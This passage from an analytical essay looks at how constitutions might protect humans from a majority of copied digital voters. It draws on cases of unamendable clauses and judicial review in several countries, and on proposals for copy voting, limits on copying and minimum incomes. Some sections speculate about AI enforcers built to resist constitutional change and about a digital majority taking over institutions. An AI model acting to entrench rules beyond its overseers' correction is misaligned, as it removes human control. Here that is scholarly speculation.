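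| Zornić refused to name an ethnic group | Could a human refuse to be classified and still vote? |
| Pilav could not stand where he lived | Would people lose their place in the human group when they uploaded their minds to a computer? |
| Outsiders could choose the Croat member | If uploaded humans kept their votes, would each of their copies have one too? |
| Children of mixed marriages may belong to no single people | Would a digital mind descended from a human count as human, and would its human parent remain a full member of the group? |

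Drafters would also have to decide whether the definition could be amended. If it couldn't, nobody could lawfully adapt it to beings the drafters had not foreseen. But if it were in an ordinary statute, a digital majority could vote to define itself as human.

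## Who decides what cannot be changed

If a constitution reserved an entitlement for humans, someone would have to decide who counted as human and whether a new law infringed the entitlement. In most countries with an unamendable core, the highest court makes such decisions. Drafters can write the core into the text or leave judges to infer it, but either way they depend on judges whom others will choose later.

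### Written clauses and judge-made limits

A written clause gives legislators better notice because they can read it before they vote, whereas judges usually announce an unwritten limit during a dispute, when one side has already acted. Peru's Constitutional Court has held that amendments may not violate the constitution's "essence", which it takes to include human dignity, popular sovereignty and the republican form of government. Abebe, in *The Constitutional Regulation of the Power of Courts to Review Constitutional Amendments*, quotes a dissenting judge who complained in 2021 that "what seems essential to my colleagues … may not seem essential to me". A written list may be incomplete, however. Italy's constitution makes only the republican form of government unamendable, but its Constitutional Court has said that other supreme principles cannot be amended either.

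Judges who find unwritten limits usually also have to claim the power to enforce them. Tommasini (2024), in *Judicial self-empowerment and unconstitutional constitutional amendments*, estimates that about two thirds of the courts that can review amendments gave themselves that power. The legal scholar Adrienne Stone, replying to Roznai, accepts that a constitution can contain unwritten limits but denies that every constitution must. If she is right, judges need evidence from their own country's constitution and can't rely on a general theory.

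Unwritten limits adapt more easily than written ones. Contiades and Fotiadou (2019), in *Constitutional Resilience and Unamendability*, warn that "what does not bend often breaks", but add that many eternity clauses use abstract terms whose meaning can develop. A precise guarantee would be less flexible. Greece and Portugal had strong constitutional social rights when the financial crisis reached them. Contiades and Fotiadou think these rights made the crisis more damaging to the two constitutions without protecting the people who held them. A minimum entitlement for humans written as a fixed sum could fail in the same way during a crash.

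Both kinds of rule depend heavily on the judges. Turkey's constitution makes secularism unamendable but lets the Constitutional Court check only whether an amendment followed the correct procedure. In 2008 the Court nevertheless annulled amendments meant to let women wear headscarves at university, because it thought they violated secularism. Garlicki and Roznai report that it has since avoided interfering with even highly controversial amendments. The constitutional lawyer Ergun Özbudun attributes this partly to the governing party's control of the judiciary.

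Written clauses can be repealed, as in Portugal, and a legislature can evade an unwritten limit by forbidding judges to apply it. Tiwari (2025), in *The Purposive Entrenchment of Constitutional Identity*, lists such bans in India and Turkey in 1971, Pakistan in 1985 and Hungary in 2013. Judges may obey the ban, or they may set it aside as India's did in *Minerva Mills*. Neither written clauses nor unwritten limits work well against gradual change.

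A written clause seems better for a specific entitlement such as a minimum income, because humans could not count on judges to infer that entitlement. But a clause that nobody can amend gives politicians more reason to fight over who interprets it, as they have in India and Germany.

### India: judges who choose judges

India's constitution of 1950 let the president appoint senior judges after consulting existing ones. In 1993 the Supreme Court held that the judges' opinion should prevail. Since then a group of the court's most senior members, called the collegium, has selected new judges. The Tribune's *Collegium system plagued by nepotism* (2026) notes that the word "collegium" does not appear in the constitution.

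In 2014 India's Parliament passed the 99th Amendment almost unanimously. According to JURIST's *India top court strikes down judicial appointment law* (2015), it replaced the five-member collegium with a six-member commission of three judges, the law minister and two "eminent persons" from outside. An accompanying statute let any two members block a candidate, so the judges could no longer appoint someone if two of the other three members objected.

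On 16 October 2015 the Supreme Court annulled the amendment by four votes to one. According to the summary in SCC Online's *2016 SCC Vol. 5 May 28, 2016 Part 1* (2016), the Court reasoned that judicial independence belongs to the basic structure, that the way judges are chosen is integral to that independence, and that the judges' primacy in choosing them is therefore part of the basic structure too. The majority feared that the government, a party to a great many cases, would pick judges who favoured it.

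The last step is the doubtful one. Jasti Chelameswar, who dissented, argued that judges can be independent without the final say over appointments, and that the collegium worked in secret. Politicians appoint the judges of many respected courts. The primacy that the majority called basic also came from the Court's own 1993 judgment, so judges had given themselves a power and then placed it beyond amendment.

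A lawyer had asked J.S. Khehar, who wrote the main opinion, to withdraw because he belonged to the collegium, but he refused. He admitted that the collegium was "not perfect", according to National Herald's *Supreme Court signals openness to considering plea to revive NJAC*, and invited suggestions for improving it. That December the Court asked the government to revise the written procedure for appointments, but the two sides could not agree. Mishra's *SC seeks Centre's response on plea to bring Collegium decisions under RTI* reports that in 2017 the Court rejected a proposal to let the government refuse candidates on national security grounds.

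The procedure remained unfinished on 18 November 2026, when the Court agreed to hear a complaint about the delay. Saxena (2026), in *SC Notice To Centre On PIL Over Delay In Finalising MoP*, reports that one of the judges, M.M. Sundresh, asked whether he should take the case, since he was a member of the collegium. The petitioner's lawyer replied that many judges would be members, and said, "That objection will never go away."

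Other judges have defended the system. In September 2026 Dipankar Datta conceded that the collegium had sometimes faltered, but wrote that "executive supremacy cannot be the cure" (Saxena, 2026, *SC Judge Rebuts 'Judges Appoint Judges' Myth*). B.R. Gavai, a former Chief Justice, also thinks it is the best system for India at present. In March 2026 he complained that the government had still not cleared some candidates whom the collegium had recommended twice, although earlier judgments require it to appoint them (The Hans India, 2026, *Collegium system best suited for India for now*). The judges therefore control who may join the bench, but the government can keep a seat empty by not making the appointment.

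A human minority might want a court whose judges choose their own successors, because no number of copied voters could choose its members. If the first judges were human, the court could keep choosing humans indefinitely, and digital citizens would have no lawful way to change that.

### Germany: a nominee's views on dignity

The two houses of the German parliament each elect half of the Federal Constitutional Court's sixteen judges, by a two-thirds majority. In 2025 the Social Democrats nominated Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf, a law professor at Potsdam. Their coalition partners, the Christian Democrats, supported her in committee on 7 July. Many Christian Democratic deputies then refused to vote for her, and on 11 July the Bundestag took her election and those of two other candidates off its agenda.

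She had served on a government commission that recommended in 2024 that abortion be lawful in the first weeks of pregnancy. In its report she wrote that there were good reasons to think the guarantee of human dignity applies only from birth. Her argument started from the Court's view that nothing can outweigh dignity. If an embryo had full human dignity, the state could not permit an abortion even to save the woman's life, but German law permits it. So either dignity can be weighed against other interests, or an embryo does not hold it in the same way. She thought an embryo has a right to life, though a weaker one than a child has after birth.

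Her opponents relied on the Court's 1975 ruling that dignity belongs to human life wherever it exists. Some also claimed that she wanted to allow abortion until birth, which she denied. On the day of the planned vote, Christian Democrats cited an allegation, which she rejected, of plagiarism in her doctoral thesis. She withdrew on 7 August, and on 25 September the Bundestag elected Sigrid Emmenegger, a federal administrative judge, in her place.

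No party had proposed to amend Article 1. Because its principles are fixed, the main lawful way to change what dignity means is to change the judges who interpret it. One new judge on a panel of eight could not have overturned the abortion rulings alone, so the deputies may have exaggerated what was at stake. The same dispute would be far more serious if the next few appointments decided whether a digital mind could hold human dignity.

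Germany has only partly protected its Constitutional Court. In December 2024 both houses of parliament wrote the number of judges and their twelve-year terms into the Basic Law, so that a simple majority could not add seats. But they left the two-thirds rule for electing judges in an ordinary statute, which a simple majority can repeal.

### Israel, Slovakia and Kenya: disputes over the power itself

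Israel has a set of Basic Laws instead of a single constitution. *The landscape of constitutional amendments* explains that the Knesset, Israel's parliament, can pass most of them by a simple majority, like ordinary laws. In July 2023, the Knesset amended one of them to stop courts from overturning decisions of the government or its ministers for being unreasonable. The amendment passed by 64 votes to none because the opposition boycotted the vote.

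All fifteen Supreme Court judges heard the challenge. On 1 January 2024, twelve of them held that the Court may review Basic Laws, at least in extreme cases, and eight voted to annul the amendment. According to the main opinion, the Knesset may not destroy Israel's character as a Jewish and democratic state, even when it is making constitutional law. Some of the seven dissenters accepted that the Court may review Basic Laws but thought this amendment did not do enough damage to justify annulling it.

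Two of the eight, including the Court's president, Esther Hayut, had retired in October and could take part only because Israeli law gives retired judges three months to finish their cases. Without them the amendment would have survived by seven votes to six. After this narrow loss, the governing parties turned to the choice of future judges. In March 2025 the Knesset changed the committee that selects judges, replacing the Bar Association's two representatives with lawyers chosen by the governing parties and the opposition, with effect from the next parliament.

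In January 2019 Slovakia's Constitutional Court annulled a constitutional amendment that required judges and judicial candidates to pass a security check. The constitution has no eternity clause, but the Court found that it has an implicit core, which includes democracy, the rule of law and the independence of courts. Garlicki and Roznai describe this as the first time a European court had annulled an amendment for violating implicit limits. In December 2020 the National Council, Slovakia's parliament, amended the constitution to bar the Court from reviewing constitutional laws.

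In September 2025, 90 of the National Council's 150 members, exactly the three fifths required, voted to write into the constitution that there are only two sexes. Transgender Slovaks could not ask the Court to test this amendment against the implicit core unless the judges first set aside the 2020 ban on such review. The ban was a response to a ruling that protected judges, but it also removed a possible defence for a small minority.

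Kenya's Supreme Court turned down the power that the Israeli and Slovak judges had claimed. President Uhuru Kenyatta and his rival Raila Odinga had agreed on a long list of constitutional changes, and their supporters collected signatures to present them as a popular initiative. The High Court held that the constitution has a basic structure, which the people could change only through public education, consultation, a constituent assembly and a referendum. The Court of Appeal agreed by five votes to two, but in March 2022 the Supreme Court rejected the doctrine, with one judge dissenting.

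The majority reasoned that Kenya's amendment procedure already has several stages, involves the public and can end in a referendum, so judges did not need to import further limits. The proposed changes still failed because six of the seven judges held that a president may not start a popular initiative. Abebe notes that several judges left open whether some implied limits exist, especially for amendments that need no referendum.

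The Kenyan reasoning is sensible where new voters are hard to create, but humans could not rely on it if copied voters controlled the referendum. The ruling on the president's role would be more useful to humans, because if a majority broke the amendment procedure, judges could annul the amendment without deciding what is fundamental.

### How often courts enforce the clauses

In *Constitutional Entrenchment Clauses as Measures of Militant Democracy*, the political scientist Michael Hein counts 114 European decisions between 1945 and 2016 on the constitutionality of amendments. In 28 of them, courts annulled amendments on the basis of an entrenchment clause, mostly in Central and Eastern Europe and Turkey after 1990. Hein judges that only about a third of these 28 rulings helped to protect democracy, human rights or the rule of law, and that the others restricted democratic decisions without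 good reason.

Hein counts rules that only make certain articles harder to amend as entrenchment clauses, so not all 28 rulings enforced an outright ban. Deciding which rulings protected democracy also takes judgment, and the count leaves out amendments that politicians never proposed because they expected to lose. Hein's *Constitutional Review of Constitutional Amendments* gives a larger total of 153 decisions for the same period. It also found that courts usually let amendments stand, and that most of the annulments harmed democracy. It attributes this pattern mainly to a country's level of democracy, the number of competing parties and how far politics influences judicial appointments.

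A court might therefore harm humans either by failing to protect them or by using their guarantee to block reforms that digital minds had good reason to want, which could turn the majority against the guarantee.

### A court for humans and digital minds

No country has had to design a court for both humans and digital minds, but existing courts suggest the strengths and weaknesses each arrangement would have.

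| Arrangement | Bias | Capture | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-human bench | Judges rule on claims against their own kind | Difficult if judges choose their successors | Weak among digital citizens |
| Mixed bench | Judges may vote in two blocs | Easy if one parliament fills every seat | Better if both groups accept the shares |
| Joint appointment | Partisan candidates tend to fail | Difficult while each group must approve | Good, unless deadlock leaves seats empty |
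| Supermajority of judges | Favours whoever gains if nothing happens | A few judges can obstruct the rest | Stronger for rulings that pass |
| Outside tribunal | Low if the outsiders have no stake | Depends on who governs other states | Disputed at home |

If all the judges were human, they would have a stake in every case about a human entitlement. Digital judges would have a stake too, so this is a reason to include both on the court rather than replace one group with the other. Excluding digital minds altogether would also imply that their judgment doesn't count. In 1880 the United States Supreme Court struck down a West Virginia law that allowed only white men on juries, partly because the exclusion branded Black citizens as inferior.

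A court with both human and digital judges would need a rule against appointing copies of the same judge. If nine judges each have a 70% chance of deciding correctly and err independently, a majority of them will be right about 90% of the time. Nine identical judges given the same papers would all make the same mistakes, so their majority would still be right only 70% of the time. Digital judges would also need fixed terms, because one appointed for life might serve indefinitely.

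Politicians could also test a digital candidate more thoroughly than any human one. Brosius-Gersdorf's opponents had to guess from her articles how she would vote. Politicians could run a copy of a digital candidate through thousands of imaginary cases and nominate only a mind that always gave the answer they wanted. If humans could run the same tests, they could spot such a candidate, but they could block it only if the system let them refuse the appointment.

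Joint appointment would give them that right. Each judge would need the approval of human and digital representatives, voting separately. If they disagreed, the effect would depend on whether judges stay in office until they are replaced. Germany's constitutional judges stay until a successor is appointed, so a deadlock doesn't leave their seats vacant. In South Korea a seat falls vacant when a judge's term ends, and in late 2024 the Constitutional Court was down to six of its nine judges. Since the court needs six votes to annul a law, any one of the six could have prevented an annulment.

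South Africa offers an encouraging precedent for having a court enforce an agreement between a minority about to lose power and the incoming majority. In 1993 the white minority government and the African National Congress agreed on principles that the final constitution had to respect. An elected assembly wrote that constitution, and in 1996 the Constitutional Court rejected the first draft for violating some of the principles. The assembly corrected the text, and the Court approved it. The agreement limited even the people writing a new constitution, but it did so only once, and both sides wanted the transition to succeed.

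Requiring a supermajority of judges would make rulings more convincing. *Kesavananda*, the Israeli annulment and Bangladesh's 2011 ruling were each decided by a single vote, so none would have reached two thirds. Tiwari thinks the Bangladeshi decision was flawed, and questions the usual view that a supermajority rule suits only well-functioning democracies. But such a rule can prevent a court from striking down laws. Peru requires five of seven votes to annul a law and once required six, which critics said made review practically impossible.

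The effect on humans would depend on which side needs the extra votes. Suppose a court has five digital judges and four human ones. If annulling an amendment takes six votes, the humans must persuade two digital colleagues to join them. If six judges must approve an amendment that reduces a human entitlement before it takes effect, the four humans can block it by themselves. Ukraine already sends proposed amendments to its Constitutional Court before adoption, though without requiring a special majority. The approval rule would be a group veto held by judges, and digital citizens would be right to treat it as one.

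An outside tribunal might avoid this division. Abebe argues that international courts can already effectively review constitutional amendments by applying treaties to them. In December 2020 the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights found that Benin had used an improper procedure to amend its constitution. But Benin had already withdrawn its citizens' right to bring new cases there. Bosnia has failed for years to carry out international court judgments against it. If digital minds outnumbered humans in every state, they would also control appointments to international courts, leaving humans without an outside tribunal.

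The hardest case is when copied voters already choose the judges. Staggered terms would only delay them. On a panel of eight judges with evenly spaced twelve-year terms, one seat opens every eighteen months, so a new majority could fill five seats within seven and a half years. A digital population doubling every six months would grow about 33,000-fold in that time. A legislature could also dismiss the judges outright instead of waiting for their terms to end, as El Salvador's did.

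Tommasini's work suggests that even judges who kept their seats might stop resisting. The Indian, Colombian and Malaysian courts in that study claimed power over amendments when rival parties were competing closely, and mostly held back when one group dominated. They also softened confrontations by choosing minor cases or giving the government the result it wanted. In Malaysia, a 1988 amendment cut back the courts' powers, and the judges recovered them only after the long-ruling coalition had weakened. A faction that could keep copying its own supporters might never weaken, so judges who waited for a better moment might never get one.

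A captured court with wide powers would be worse for humans than a court with none, because it could annul their guarantee, as the Honduran judges annulled the term limit. Abebe recommends that constitutions state which principles judges may use to review amendments, who may bring a case and how many judges must agree. Captured judges might ignore these limits, but they would have to do so openly.

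## Which designs would protect humans from a digital majority

Five designs could protect a human minority from a majority of copied digital voters: a higher voting threshold, an eternity clause, limits on amendment that judges infer, a rule requiring human consent, and control of copying and of copies' votes. Opponents who can't amend a guarantee could still defeat it by getting judges to reinterpret it, taking over the court, replacing the constitution, or changing the legal meaning of "human". They could also make it worthless through ordinary law, for example by setting a guaranteed minimum income too low to live on.

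The ratings below are rough judgments, based mainly on what happened in Germany, India, El Salvador, Cyprus and the other countries that have tried such rules. They assume competent drafting, in which the eternity clause also protects itself and the amendment procedure, and the consent rule covers any law that reduces the entitlement.

| Attack | Higher threshold | Eternity clause | Judge-made limits | Human consent rule | Control of copying or copies' votes |
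|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Weak | Strong | Fair | Strong | Strong |
| Reinterpretation | Weak | Weak | Weak | Fair | Fair |
| Capture of the court | Weak | Weak | Very weak | Fair | Strong |
| Replacement of the constitution | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Fair |
| Redefinition of "human" | Weak | Fair | Fair | Very weak | Strong |
| Emptying by ordinary law | None | Fair | Weak | Strong | Strong |

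Raising the vote threshold for amendments protects humans least, because a digital bloc that keeps doubling would soon have the extra votes. An eternity clause protects them from ordinary laws better than judge-made limits on amendments do. German judges have annulled benefit rules that breached human dignity, which Germany's eternity clause covers, while India's basic structure doctrine doesn't directly limit ordinary statutes. Both kinds of protection depend on who sits on the court.

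A consent rule protects humans well against ordinary laws but poorly against a new definition of "human". If a legislature declared digital minds human, an eternity clause that guaranteed a minimum income would become expensive because it would cover them too. Under a consent rule, the digital minds would also share the power to veto changes to the entitlement, and could instead consent to its removal. Drafters could reduce this danger by requiring the existing human members to approve any change in the definition.

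Limits on copying get the best ratings because they work earlier, by stopping the hostile majority from forming. The ratings hold only while someone enforces the limits, and they don't cover a digital population that grows slowly and lawfully until it can repeal the limits itself. The most promising combination is probably to limit copying and require human consent before anyone relaxes the limits.

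### Could copied minds claim to be the people?

No design in the table is strong against replacement of the constitution, since Roznai's theory leaves the people free to adopt a new one. With 792 billion digital minds among 800 billion citizens, the digital minds could claim to be the people. Rapid growth in their numbers would not obviously defeat that claim, since a nation keeps its constituent power when its population grows quickly through births.

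The claim assumes, however, that each copy counts as a separate member of the people. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) imagine AI systems that can split into identical duplicates, merge, and restore themselves from a saved state. They doubt there is a clear answer to how many persons such a system contains. Suppose a company made all 792 billion minds from one loyal original the day before a vote on a new constitution. People hold votes to find out what many individuals think, but this vote would show only the views the company had chosen to copy.

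Digital minds that all started as the same program would be a people in most ordinary senses after twenty years of different work and friendships. So the objection to a copied majority applies best to a bloc suddenly copied from a single source, and hardly at all to an old and varied digital population. Courts could not enforce this distinction once the new constitution took effect, but it might help officials and soldiers decide whom to obey.

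Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also ask whether humans and artificial persons would share one constitution. They mention an alternative in which the two groups live under something like the law of peoples, the philosopher John Rawls's principles for relations between societies. With separate constitutions, digital minds would have no more right to replace the human one than Indians have to replace Nepal's. But the two groups would still compete for land and energy, and humans would have only a treaty with a far larger neighbour. India abolished its princes' privileges despite written agreements with them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar leave open whether the two groups would share a constitution, and whether a human could choose to join the one governing artificial persons.

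### Copies that share a vote

Shulman and Bostrom test rules for digital minds by asking whether people would accept the same rules for humans with the same powers. They expect that governments would limit births if people had a reactor that could turn garden debris into a baby every few minutes, because otherwise a few irresponsible parents could bankrupt any welfare system. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would presumably stop anyone from winning elections by buying the most duplicates. Similar limits on digital minds may then be acceptable.

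Under one proposed rule, creators would share their own voting power with the copies they make. If the shares are equal, a mind that makes 999 copies keeps a thousandth of a vote and each copy gets the same, so the total stays at one. Nobody has to settle how many persons the group contains, either, because splitting or merging would not change its total vote.

The rule becomes less fair with time. A copy that has lived independently for thirty years would still have a thousandth of a vote, while a human child gets a whole one at eighteen. Drafters could let each copy's share grow with age, but then copying would again become a way to gain votes, after a delay. The rule also covers only copies, and a mind trained from scratch has no original whose vote it could share. If such minds received full votes, companies would train new ones instead of copying, or alter each copy just enough for it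 to count as new. If they received none, they would be denied a vote because of how somebody else had made them.

Doing nothing would be worse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) accepts that digital beings with moral standing seem to deserve political representation, but warns that giving every running AI one vote would favour whichever AIs copied themselves fastest.

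Governments could also limit the copying of digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom suggest making prospective parents deposit enough money to meet their offspring's needs, or allocating reproduction permits by quota. They also suggest that copies made by illegal mass replication might have less political power than similar minds with a lawful origin, so that nobody gains by making them. Although this would penalise the copies for their maker's offence, Bostrom and Shulman defend it as a practical exception that does not deny the copies' equal moral status.

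Enforcing limits on copying digital minds would require governments to inspect privately owned computers. To protect privacy, Bostrom and Shulman propose a digital inspector that sees everything, reports only whether a crime is taking place, and then erases its memory of the visit. A country with strict limits would also have to control who becomes a citizen, since minds copied lawfully abroad could move there.

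Whoever issues permits partly chooses the electorate, so a governing party could license the minds that supported it and refuse the rest. A lottery, or equal quotas for every existing citizen, would give officials less discretion.

### Building minds that respect human protections

Humans would need less legal protection if the majority did not want to attack them. Shulman and Bostrom therefore consider creating a supermajority of digital minds with very good lives and a disposition to uphold human protections, including when they design later generations. They compare this with the common view that it is acceptable to protect minorities with expensive needs, such as elderly people, disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family. Protections for royalty can be withdrawn, however, as when India amended its constitution in 1971 to abolish the payments it had guaranteed to its former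 princes.

Giving digital minds loyal dispositions could help against every attack in the table, including replacement of the constitution, but only if nearly all developers cooperate. Suppose 99% of digital minds are loyal to the arrangement and double in number every six months, while 1% are hostile and double every three. The hostile minds would make up two thirds of the digital population in less than four years. So this proposal also depends on limits on copying.

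Shulman and Bostrom doubt whether it is right to engineer minds to agree. Parents teach children to respect their elders, but many people would object to editing an embryo's genes so that the child could hardly feel otherwise. They see two differences in the digital case. Programmers have to give a digital mind some set of preferences, so there may be no natural default to respect. A digital mind might also be free of the conflict that an engineered human could have between engineered wishes and deeper ones. Shulman and Bostrom say they cannot fully evaluate the concern.

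In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman think that designing AIs with particular motivations is not generally wrong. But they don't think informed consent reliably protects even an AI as capable as a human adult. Someone may have engineered the consent, or an unusually compliant mind may copy itself to meet demand until the copies form an enormous exploited underclass. They also advise against creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of their own creation. By this standard, digital citizens' support for a human entitlement would prove little if their makers had built it in. Their support would be more convincing if they also lived well and could change their opinions.

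In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) are more worried about aligning digital minds. They describe Emma, an imaginary emulation that a company builds from thousands of human brain scans and then makes safe by confining her, watching her and modifying her goals. They argue that if a mind merits moral consideration, this process could easily wrong it through deception, suffering or destruction. They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such minds until these problems are resolved, though they don't claim it is impossible to do so ethically.

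Bostrom and Shulman also discuss AI systems that would enforce a constitution or minority rights permanently, with exact copies replacing one another so that their commitment never weakened. Such enforcers could resist even a new constitution, because they would go on obeying the old one. Humans and digital minds might build them together, but this fails if one side can hide a flaw from the other, and humans would probably be the side that missed it. Humans could instead design the enforcers and let the digital minds inspect them, if humans were still capable of designing something good enough.

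The same technology could make a terrible rule permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that agreements enforced this way might last indefinitely, even if both parties came to regret them. With this technology, the Congress of 1861 could have kept slavery in place even if a later generation wanted to abolish it. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many specific permanent choices early, which supports protecting a few minimum guarantees and leaving most other matters open.

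### State laws that deny AI personhood

Some American states deny AI systems legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counted four such laws by 1 September 2026, in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023), Utah (2024) and Tennessee. Tennessee's legislature sent the newest of these to the governor in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026), although The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in June. Legislators in twelve states have introduced similar bills since 2022. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but AI Frontiers does not list it among the enacted laws.

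Under Idaho's law, reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, AI, natural features, animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". Companies keep their legal personhood. The law predates ChatGPT, and public debate at the time was mostly about environmentalism and animal rights. Newer bills focus on AI, and some also declare that it is not conscious, which is a scientific question that legislators cannot settle by voting. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that many of the bills have almost the same wording and have met virtually no organised opposition.

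State laws that deny AI personhood are ordinary statutes that a later legislature can repeal by a simple majority, so The Regulatory Review overstates their legal force when it criticises them for closing the question permanently. The laws mainly stop judges from recognising AI persons. They might keep digital minds off the electoral roll for as long as human voters wanted, but they would not protect humans once digital minds had the vote.

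Statutes can also widen the definition of a person. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out that Idaho and Utah, which deny personhood to AI, have adopted laws declaring that embryos are people. A legislature with a digital majority would therefore have precedents for changing the legal definition of a person.

AI Frontiers suggests a narrower law that would ban only AI voting. Legislators could still let AI systems own property or sign contracts, which some scholars think would make it easier to hold them responsible for harm. Such a status could be as limited as a corporation's. Alexander and Simon (2026) explain in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that a state creates corporate persons and may dissolve them, whereas natural persons have fundamental rights that no state can revoke. Corporate status without a vote would suit an AI agent with no moral status, but a mind that has moral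 status would live at the government's discretion.

### Persons who may feel nothing

A digital mind, as defined here, has moral status, which most philosophers who discuss AI think depends on sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI agent without sentience could still be a full political person, because it could have the two "moral powers" that make someone a full and equal member of society in Rawls's *Political Liberalism*. These are a sense of justice, meaning the ability to understand and act on fair terms of cooperation, and the ability to form, revise and pursue a conception of a good life.

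Some oppose adding sentience as a further requirement because philosophers and scientists disagree about what it is. Rawls wanted political principles that reasonable citizens could accept without first settling such disputes. Humans also cannot prove their own sentience to a determined sceptic. A sentience test would therefore require excluded minds to supply evidence that nobody can, and it would make the state examine its citizens' inner lives.

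That leaves four options. A society could add the sentience requirement anyway, abandon Rawls's account of the person, admit artificial persons on the same terms as humans, or admit them and work out different terms. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively prefer the last, though Lazar defended abandoning Rawls's account in 2023. They do not think present AI systems have the two powers, or that future ones will acquire them unless developers deliberately design for it.

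The argument is persuasive if one already accepts Rawls's reasons for keeping disputed philosophy out of politics. A critic can reply that a minimum income exists to prevent suffering and early death, and that a system with no experiences wouldn't feel the loss of its income. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would answer that resources also help persons pursue their aims, and that a liberal state doesn't consider how citizens feel about what they receive. The critic's point still seems strong when there aren't enough resources for everyone.

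Their standard also fits infants and people with severe intellectual disabilities badly, because they may lack one or both powers. Critics have found Rawls's treatment of them inadequate. A human guarantee based on the two powers might leave out the people who need it most. Germany's formula, membership of the human species, covers them but excludes every digital mind.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that Rawls assumed people are roughly equal in strength, so that none can dominate the rest and everyone has reason to cooperate. An AI that can copy itself and survive indefinitely may not need human cooperation. If so, humans would have to secure fair terms early, while digital minds still depended on them for hardware and electricity.

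### The case for and against protecting humans alone

Humans could claim special protection because they are physically vulnerable. Shulman and Bostrom expect that firms might keep producing digital minds until wages fell to the cost of running one more, which could be too little for a human to live on. A human in that position could starve to death, while a digital mind that ran out of money could stop running without dying. Alexander and Simon argue that switching off an AI is usually reversible if its stored state is preserved. They make this argument to defend mandatory off-switches for dangerous systems, but it also applies to digital minds that can't pay to keep running.

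Vulnerability is also a reason to protect some digital minds. The same fall in wages could ruin those that newer versions had made obsolete, and owners might erase them while they were young, even though they could have lived very long lives. Suspending a mind and never restarting it is also hard to distinguish from killing it. Vulnerability therefore justifies protecting whoever would otherwise die, which would include most humans and some digital minds.

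Another argument is that humans have a prior claim because they were here first, they built the digital minds, and existing institutions made promises to them. Shulman and Bostrom mention theories on which a community may favour its own members, as states do when they give more to poor citizens than to poorer foreigners. But digital minds that work as administrators, advisers or factory workers would belong to the community too, perhaps more closely than humans on the other side of the world. The prior claim is strongest before the minds are created, because humans could still decline to create beings whose needs would overwhelm their own. Once the minds exist, they could object, as people born into slavery could, that being born into an arrangement doesn't make it fair.

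Shulman and Bostrom hold that two beings with the same functions and conscious experiences have the same moral status, whatever material they run on and however they came into existence. A rule that favoured humans merely for being biological would conflict with this view. A rule could still treat humans and digital minds differently because their needs differ. Shulman and Bostrom point out that doctors may give a scarce life-saving treatment to a younger patient without giving the older one a lower moral status.

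The best argument for a human guarantee is probably that it would be a compromise. People disagree about how much digital minds matter, and may remain uncertain long after they have to decide. Reserving a small share for humans would protect them if people wrongly concluded that everything should go to digital minds, while taking very little from those minds. It would also give humans and digital minds less reason to fight. This argument supports a small guarantee much better than a large one, and it gives humans no reason to deny digital minds a guarantee of their own.

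### One minimum, three ways to fund it

Suppose a society has 1,000 units of resources, and a minimum living requires 1 unit per billion minds. Guaranteeing that minimum to 8 billion humans requires 8 units. Extending it to 792 billion digital minds brings the total to 800. If the digital population then doubles to 1,584 billion, the total rises to 1,592 units, which is more than the society has.

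| Rule | Units for humans | Units per billion digital minds, at 792 billion | Units per billion digital minds, at 1,584 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only minimum | 8 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| Universal minimum | At least 8 | At least 1 | Impossible to fund |
| Fixed human share of 10% | 100 | 1.14 | 0.57 |

At the larger population, a human-only minimum would leave digital minds, on average, with less than they need to live on. But abolishing it and dividing everything equally would raise each digital mind's portion by only 0.3%, and every human would fall below the minimum. Doing the same with the fixed 10% share would raise each digital mind's portion by almost 11%. Humans would also find the fixed share harder to defend, because it gives them twelve and a half times what they need.

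A much smaller fixed share could instead leave humans with too little. Under Shulman and Bostrom's compromise of 0.01%, humans in this society would get 0.1 units, an eightieth of their minimum. The economy would have to grow to 80,000 units before that share could support them. Until then, a constitution that used this compromise would also need to guarantee them a minimum.

The universal minimum is the easiest to justify, because it treats nobody as a lesser citizen, but it fails soonest, when the money runs out at 992 billion digital minds. If their number doubled every six months, it would grow from 792 billion to 992 billion in about two months. Requiring creators to deposit their offspring's living costs would prevent the shortfall, because doubling from 792 billion would require another 792 units, and only 200 would remain after everyone received the minimum.

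If digital minds needed fewer resources, that would delay the problem but not remove it. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, so each digital mind would need 1/120 as much energy as a human. Supporting 792 billion of them would then take only 6.6 units, and the society could support seven more doublings, which would take three and a half years at the same pace.

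A universal minimum could also promise different things to different minds. Humans would receive food, housing and medicine, while digital minds would receive secure storage when money was short and running time when it was not. If storage cost a thousandth of the minimum living, preserving all 1,584 billion digital minds would take about 1.6 units. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar recommend roughly this approach, in which each group has a claim suited to its needs. Digital minds might reasonably accept it if the constitution also guaranteed that stored minds would run again. Without that guarantee, the digital majority could fairly complain that its members might be left in storage indefinitely while humans were promised a life.
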